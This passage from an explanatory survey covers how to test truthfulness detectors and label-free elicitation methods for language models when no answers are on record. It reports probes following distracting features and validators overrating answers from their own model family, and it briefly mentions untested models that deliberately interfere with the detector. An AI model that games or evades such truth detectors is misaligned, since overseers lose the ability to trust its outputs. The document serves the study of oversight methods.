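Only weighted combinations of many probes avoided the problem on LIAR, but they failed on a set of online comments. On that set, most methods responded to whether a comment was toxic even when the prompt asked whether it was sexually explicit. The one exception was a prompting method that had failed on LIAR, so a developer without labels could not have known which method to pick.

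### Unbalanced training sets

One step in CCS can make it fail when nearly all the claims in its training set are true. Before training, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state and the average "No" state from each "No" state, to remove the effect of the word itself. If every claim is correct, every "Yes" is true and every "No" is false, so the subtraction also removes the difference between true and false.

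Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. As expected, CCS and a similar label-free probe did much worse with only correct solutions than with a balanced set. By the same reasoning, they should also have done much worse with only incorrect solutions, but both did at least as well as with a balanced set. The paper does not explain the difference.

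The harmful case is probably more common in practice, because most answers from a capable model are right. A developer could use a rough detector to pick a more balanced training set, but Canavan and colleagues point out that this detector could itself follow a distracting feature.

### Mathematics mixed with political values

For the third difficulty, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with value claims, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and used Llama 3.1 70B. A good method should give correct solutions very high truth scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between. AUROC on the mathematics cannot show whether the political scores are sensible, so the researchers added a measure called relative confidence. If $G$ is the set of scores on GSM8K, $P$ the set on political claims, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ their averages, it is

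$$\frac{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\text{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

The denominator is the variance of all the scores when both sets count equally. Suppose two correct solutions score 4 and two incorrect ones score −4. The AUROC on mathematics is 1, and the variance of these scores is 16. The relative confidence then depends on the scores of four political claims:

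| Political scores | Calculation | Relative confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 8 / (8 + 0.5 + 0) | 94% |
| 4, 4, −4, −4 | 8 / (8 + 8 + 0) | 50% |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 / (8 + 0 + 16) | 33% |

In the top row, the method gives high confidence to mathematical solutions and lower confidence to political claims. In the middle row, it gives both the same high confidence. In the bottom row, it gives every political claim higher confidence than any correct mathematical solution.

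Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but no easy-to-hard or unsupervised method reached a relative confidence of 60%. Even at 60%, if the two averages were equal, the political scores would have two thirds the variance of the mathematics scores. A probe trained on the hidden labels, with a target of 0.5 for political claims, did well on both measures. The hidden states therefore contained the information needed, but the other methods did not extract it.

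The methods failed for different reasons. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that some purely unsupervised methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics, similar to the case in the bottom row of the table. A method that repeatedly fed the model's own predictions back into the prompt marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

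This mixture is a poor imitation of questions that are too hard to answer. An unsolved mathematical problem has a right answer and looks much like a solved one, while a value claim differs from a sum in both subject and wording. Canavan and colleagues call the mixture unrealistic and say that the sharp contrast led some methods to sort examples by source. A fairer test might mix problems the model can solve with similar ones it cannot.

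### What the successes and failures have in common

The positive and negative results are compatible. Unsupervised methods come close to training on true labels on ordinary GSM8K problems, but most of them get worse when a professor's opinion is added to the same problems. They seem to pick out whichever feature is most prominent in the model and fits the task. That feature is usually correctness on standard benchmarks, so high scores there are weak evidence that the methods will work on a task where another feature might be more prominent. Easy labels help only if they rule out the competing feature.

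Canavan and colleagues chose features that were already known to mislead language models, so the failure rates on their datasets are not estimates of how often the same failures would occur in real tasks. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, including the full version of ICM, or models that deliberately interfere with the detector. They also made the tests easier for the probes by using labels to choose the layer and to decide which end of a label-free probe meant "true".

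None of these experiments includes a false belief that every expert shares, because to include one, researchers would have to know that it was false. The nearest substitutes are popular misconceptions that experts have since corrected.

Canavan and colleagues worry most that failures on real tasks would go unnoticed. In their experiments, they could tell from the hidden labels that a method had followed the professor or the political leaning. On a real task, a developer without those labels would see only confident scores.

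## How can a detector be tested when no answer is on record?

In experiments with hidden answers, researchers uncover the answers at the end and use them to grade the detector. When no answer is on record, they need other evidence. They can ask models and people to check a response, look for contradictions between responses, or wait for someone to settle the question. They can also grade the detector on something other than truth.

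### Asking models and people to check

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites and used simple rules to keep those that were at least two years old, had many views and votes, and had received no answers at all. This left 33,916. GPT-4o then tried to answer each one, and o4-mini judged whether the question was clear, objective and solvable in principle, and how likely GPT-4o and human experts were to get it right. This left 7,685 hard questions, and people chose the final 500 from these. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some may be unsolved only because nobody has paid them enough attention.

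To screen answers to these questions, they built "validators", detectors made from language models. In the default version, a model guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question. It then checks the answer's facts and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each check runs three times, and a single failure rejects the answer.

The researchers tested validators on about 500 answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that the validator accepted.

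| Validator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 22% | 13% | 91% |
| o3, three-stage pipeline | 82% | 31% | 34% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pipelines, both must accept | 85% | 40% | 25% |

The accuracy figures are misleading because only about 13% of the answers were right, so a validator that rejected everything would be about 87% accurate. Precision is more informative. An answer that both pipelines accepted was about three times as likely to be right as an average answer, but it was still probably wrong.

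Validator verdicts would therefore make poor labels for grading another detector. The percentages work out to 40 accepted answers across the two pipelines, 24 of them wrong, and 460 rejected answers, 49 of them right. At these error rates, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would score 0.60 under the earlier formula, which assumes random label errors. The errors may not be random, since Nie and colleagues found that simple validators overrated answers from their own model family. The o3 pipeline largely removed this bias. But when six validators ranked five models by how many of each model's answers they accepted, four of the models came first under at least one validator.

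Sampling many answers and taking a vote is another common substitute for an answer key. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that voting requires answers that can be reduced to something comparable, such as a number or a yes or no. Research problems often have no such answer.

On the 500 unsolved questions, the validator accepted 75 answers from o3-pro, 44 from o3 and none from GPT-4o. Across all the models, 144 questions had at least one accepted answer. By 22 September 2025, experts or the people who asked the questions had checked 91 of the 144 and confirmed a correct answer to ten. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent references, which the validator had missed.

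In June 2026, the leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page still showed ten solved questions. GPT-5 had been added with 88 accepted answers, more than any other model, but people had confirmed none of them. The leaderboard does not show how many of the 88 anyone had checked, so a lack of reviewers may explain why none were confirmed, even if some are correct. Expert checking can provide good labels, but in this project it has not kept up with the models.

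### Looking for contradictions

Two responses that contradict each other cannot both be right, even if nobody knows the answer. If a model gives a team a 20% chance of winning the 2030 World Cup but only a 15% chance of getting past the group stage, at least one of these forecasts is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a general test by finding inputs whose true answers must be related in a known way, then checking whether the model's outputs have the same relation.

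The first system tested was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It scores each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and castling is not possible, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. Among 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search that targeted failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

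In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the same suspect's criminal record worse.

Contradictions were much more common in forecasts. The table shows how often two language models broke each rule by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
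| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 31% | 13% |
| Quantities such as sports records move only one way over time | 42% | 16% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced violations of the first rule from 11% to 3%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 13% to 17%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 59% to 69%. If a model passes one check after such a change, that is therefore weak evidence that it has become more consistent overall.

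Contradictions also put limits on a model's error rate. Suppose a model labels 100 statements and their negations as true or false, and in 20 of the pairs it gives both the same label. Exactly one label in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 labels are wrong. In each of the other 80 pairs, both labels are right or both are wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

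A developer can use the same pairs to test a detector's calibration without an answer key. Exactly half of the 40 contradictory verdicts are wrong, so if the detector gives them an average risk of 0.1, its scores for them are 0.4 too low on average. This test covers only the contradictory verdicts, and it cannot show whether the detector gives the wrong verdict in each pair the higher risk score.

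To measure how serious a contradiction is, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treated forecasts as prices in a betting market. They calculated the profit someone could guarantee by betting against them. If a model gives probability $p$ to an event and $q$ to its opposite, the profit is

$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

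Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.01, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.06. Each pair's total differs from 1 by 0.1, but an error of that size matters more when the forecasts are near 0 or 1.

The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy on questions that had already been resolved. Across forecasters built from eight language models, overall inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the dataset and the measure. The most useful check, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.92, compared the probability of two events both happening with the probability of the first multiplied by that of the second given the first. The check on opposites was unreliable, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.67 on one dataset but −0.36 and −0.13 on the other.

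Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. But error rates on college-level exam questions correlated with the Brier score at only 0.38 and 0.55, so the consistency checks seem to add some information. The checks can help a developer choose between forecasters before the outcomes are known, but they do not show which of a forecaster's predictions are wrong.

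A consistent model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that gives every event a 50% chance passes several of the checks. Paleka and colleagues also tried adjusting forecasts until they agreed with each other, which did not reliably improve accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to reconcile related forecasts from GPT-5.1. It removed every contradiction they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model they trained for the task improved the Brier score by 9% and reduced inconsistency by 82% to 90%, but that improvement depended on an answer key because the training used the outcomes of past questions.

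### Waiting for the answer

Some questions with no answer on record are answered later. To test a detector on them, a developer has to record its scores before the answers are known and keep the model unchanged.

A forecast can be checked against what eventually happens. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compared models' confidence with the outcomes of 300 questions from a prediction market. Every model was overconfident, with expected calibration error ranging from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

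A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) points out that future events are partly random, so counting right and wrong predictions is a limited way to grade probabilities. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 20% chance, about 20 should happen, but any number from 12 to 28 would be unsurprising. The long-range questions on which people most need help also take the longest to resolve. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 consistency checks on events up to 2028 so that researchers could test forecasts before the outcomes are known.

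In mathematics, a computer-checked proof can provide a more certain answer key, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they checked a Lean proof of the hypothesis within a day. Experts had already verified that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separately written programs confirmed that the proof is valid.

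*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check showing that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein's readable guide to the proof was still a draft on 22 November and relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove, so the answer key was available before the guide was complete.

If a developer had recorded a detector's score for the answer "the Riemann hypothesis is true" in October 2026, they could now mark that answer correct. They still could not tell whether a proof the model gave in October was valid, because a faulty proof can have a true conclusion. Someone would have to translate the proof into Lean or check it by hand.

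One label is also far too few to measure AUROC or calibration. This one cannot show whether a detector's scores depend on what is true or only on what experts believe, because most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true and either kind of detector would have given "true" a low risk. Conjectures that turn out differently than experts expected would be a better test.

*OEIS Open* (2026) uses many lesser-known conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. It counts a conjecture as resolved only if a model formally proves the conjecture or its negation. The formal statement may not match the original conjecture, so a valid proof could settle a different question. Later models may also learn published proofs in training, so *OEIS Open* suggests testing each of them only on conjectures that were still unresolved when its training data ended.

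Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, compared a model's confidence, recorded in advance, with its results on open problems. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and give each a probability of success. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it resolved than to the others. The ranking was more reliable than the probabilities themselves, as in many of the transfer tests.

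This test measured whether the model could predict its own success, not whether it could detect an error in a finished proof. The model also chose only conjectures it was fairly confident about, so the results cannot show whether low probabilities would have been justified.

### When only some answers are settled

Expert checking and waiting both leave some responses unsettled. Suppose a model gives 100 responses, 60 are later settled, and 48 of those are right. Accuracy on the settled responses is 80%. But the other 40 could all be wrong or all be right, so accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. This range is as wide as the unsettled share, so collecting 10,000 responses would not narrow it if 40% were still unsettled.

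The observed 80% would be a fair estimate if the settled responses were a random sample, but some kinds of response are easier to settle than others. In the UQ project, people had checked accepted answers to 91 questions and confirmed answers to ten of them, or 11%. Another 53 questions had accepted answers that had not been checked, so the true share for all 144 questions could be anywhere from 7% to 44%. Nie and colleagues say the checked answers were biased towards wrong ones, because it is easier to prove an answer wrong than right. If so, the true share is probably above 11%.

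The bias can also go the other way, because a response with a valid formal proof can be settled at once, while a false claim may stay open for years if nobody finds a counterexample. Knowing the direction of the bias narrows the range of possible accuracy. In the example with 100 responses, the true accuracy is between 80% and 88% if wrong responses are easier to settle, and between 48% and 80% if right ones are easier.

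All of these calculations require the total number of attempts. News of AI solving an open problem usually omits the problems it failed to solve. The research group Epoch AI built a fixed set of open problems partly for this reason. *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the set as a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics.

Unsettled responses affect a detector's score even more than the model's accuracy. Suppose a detector simply flags some of the 100 responses as risky:

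| Response | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settled and wrong | 9 | 3 |
| Settled and right | 12 | 36 |
| Unsettled | 20 | 20 |

On the settled responses, the detector flags 75% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. If every flagged unsettled response is wrong and every unflagged one is right, the AUROC over all 100 responses is 0.86. If every flagged unsettled response is right and every unflagged one is wrong, it is 0.41. The detector could therefore be worse than chance overall, even though it does fairly well on the settled responses.

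Labeling any unsettled response narrows the range for the model's accuracy by one percentage point, but the choice of response matters when testing the detector. A user who trusts the unflagged responses needs to know how many of them are wrong. Of the 39 unflagged responses that are settled, 3 (8%) are wrong. Depending on the other 20, the error rate over all 59 unflagged responses could be anywhere from 5% to 39%, and only labels for those 20 can narrow that range.

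Those labels also narrow the range of possible AUROCs the most in this example. If people settle all 20 and find two wrong, the AUROC must be between 0.64 and 0.84. If they instead settle the 20 flagged responses and find nine wrong, it could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.78. UQ has a similar gap in its labels, because people reviewed answers that the validator had accepted. Their verdicts therefore don't show how many right answers it rejected. On Humanity's Last Exam, the o3 pipeline rejected about two thirds of the right answers.

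If people can label only some of the unsettled responses, they should choose which ones at random. If they draw 20 of the 40 at random, settle all 20, and find ten right, the true accuracy must be between 58% and 78%. Because the draw was random, they can also estimate how many of the remaining 20 are right, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of about 62% to 74%. If they had chosen the 20 easiest to settle, only the wider range would hold. The same applies if they draw at random but give up on the hard ones, which may be unavoidable for questions that nobody can answer.

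Contradictions between responses can narrow the range of possible accuracy without any labels. If ten of the 40 unsettled responses form five contradictory pairs of yes-or-no verdicts, exactly five of the ten are right, and the range narrows from 48–88% to 53–83%.

### Grading against the model's own behaviour

Researchers can score every response if they choose a target they can measure without a recorded answer. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose "faithful uncertainty", which means that the confidence a model expresses should match how consistent its answers are when researchers ask it the same question repeatedly.

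Yona and colleagues argue that with current detectors, a model that avoids errors by refusing to answer must also withhold many correct answers. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was about 28%. They would rather have the model give uncertain answers and mark them as uncertain. They redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so a false answer with a suitable warning would not count as one.

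To measure faithfulness, researchers sample $k$ more answers to the same question. The model's confidence in a claim $A$ is the share of these that do not contradict it:

$$\text{conf}(A)=1-\frac{\text{number of samples that contradict }A}{k}$$

An LLM judge then estimates how likely a reader would think the claim is, based only on the wording of the response. Yona and colleagues call this the claim's decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two over all the claims in a response:

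$$\text{faithfulness}=1-\text{average of }\left|\text{dec}(A)-\text{conf}(A)\right|$$

Suppose a model answers that the cancer drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, and four of ten further samples contradict this, so its confidence is 0.6. If the model writes "probably KRAS G12C" and the judge rates the decisiveness at 0.7, the faithfulness is 0.9. If it gives the answer without hedging, the decisiveness is 1 and the faithfulness is 0.6.

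A model whose answers are mostly stable could get a high average by always sounding certain. If its confidence is 1 on 90% of questions and 0 on the rest, always sounding certain would give an average faithfulness of 0.9. Yona and colleagues therefore average within each level of confidence first and then weight every level equally, which lowers the score in this example to 0.5. They report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence.

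Measuring faithfulness doesn't require a right answer, so researchers can do it on any benchmark, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, points out. They can sample a model's verdict on P versus NP as easily as its answer to a trivia question. They can also grade a detector without a right answer, by testing whether its scores predict how often new samples contradict the model's original answer. Kossen and colleagues' entropy probes are already trained to predict a similar quantity.

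Chen and colleagues argue that uncertainty has no ground truth because nobody can say how uncertain a model should be about a given question. Faithful uncertainty offers one answer to this objection, because Yona and colleagues define the right level of uncertainty by the model's own behaviour. This makes the right level measurable, but the score no longer depends on whether the answer is true.

If a model repeats the misconception about old window panes in every sample, its confidence is 1, so stating the claim without hedging gets a perfect score for faithfulness. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only giving models more knowledge can fix them. They also warn that a model might learn to imitate careful wording without using any information about its own uncertainty, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure.

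Measuring faithfulness may be harder on research questions than on trivia. The method requires checking whether two answers contradict each other, which is easy for two dates but hard for two long proofs.
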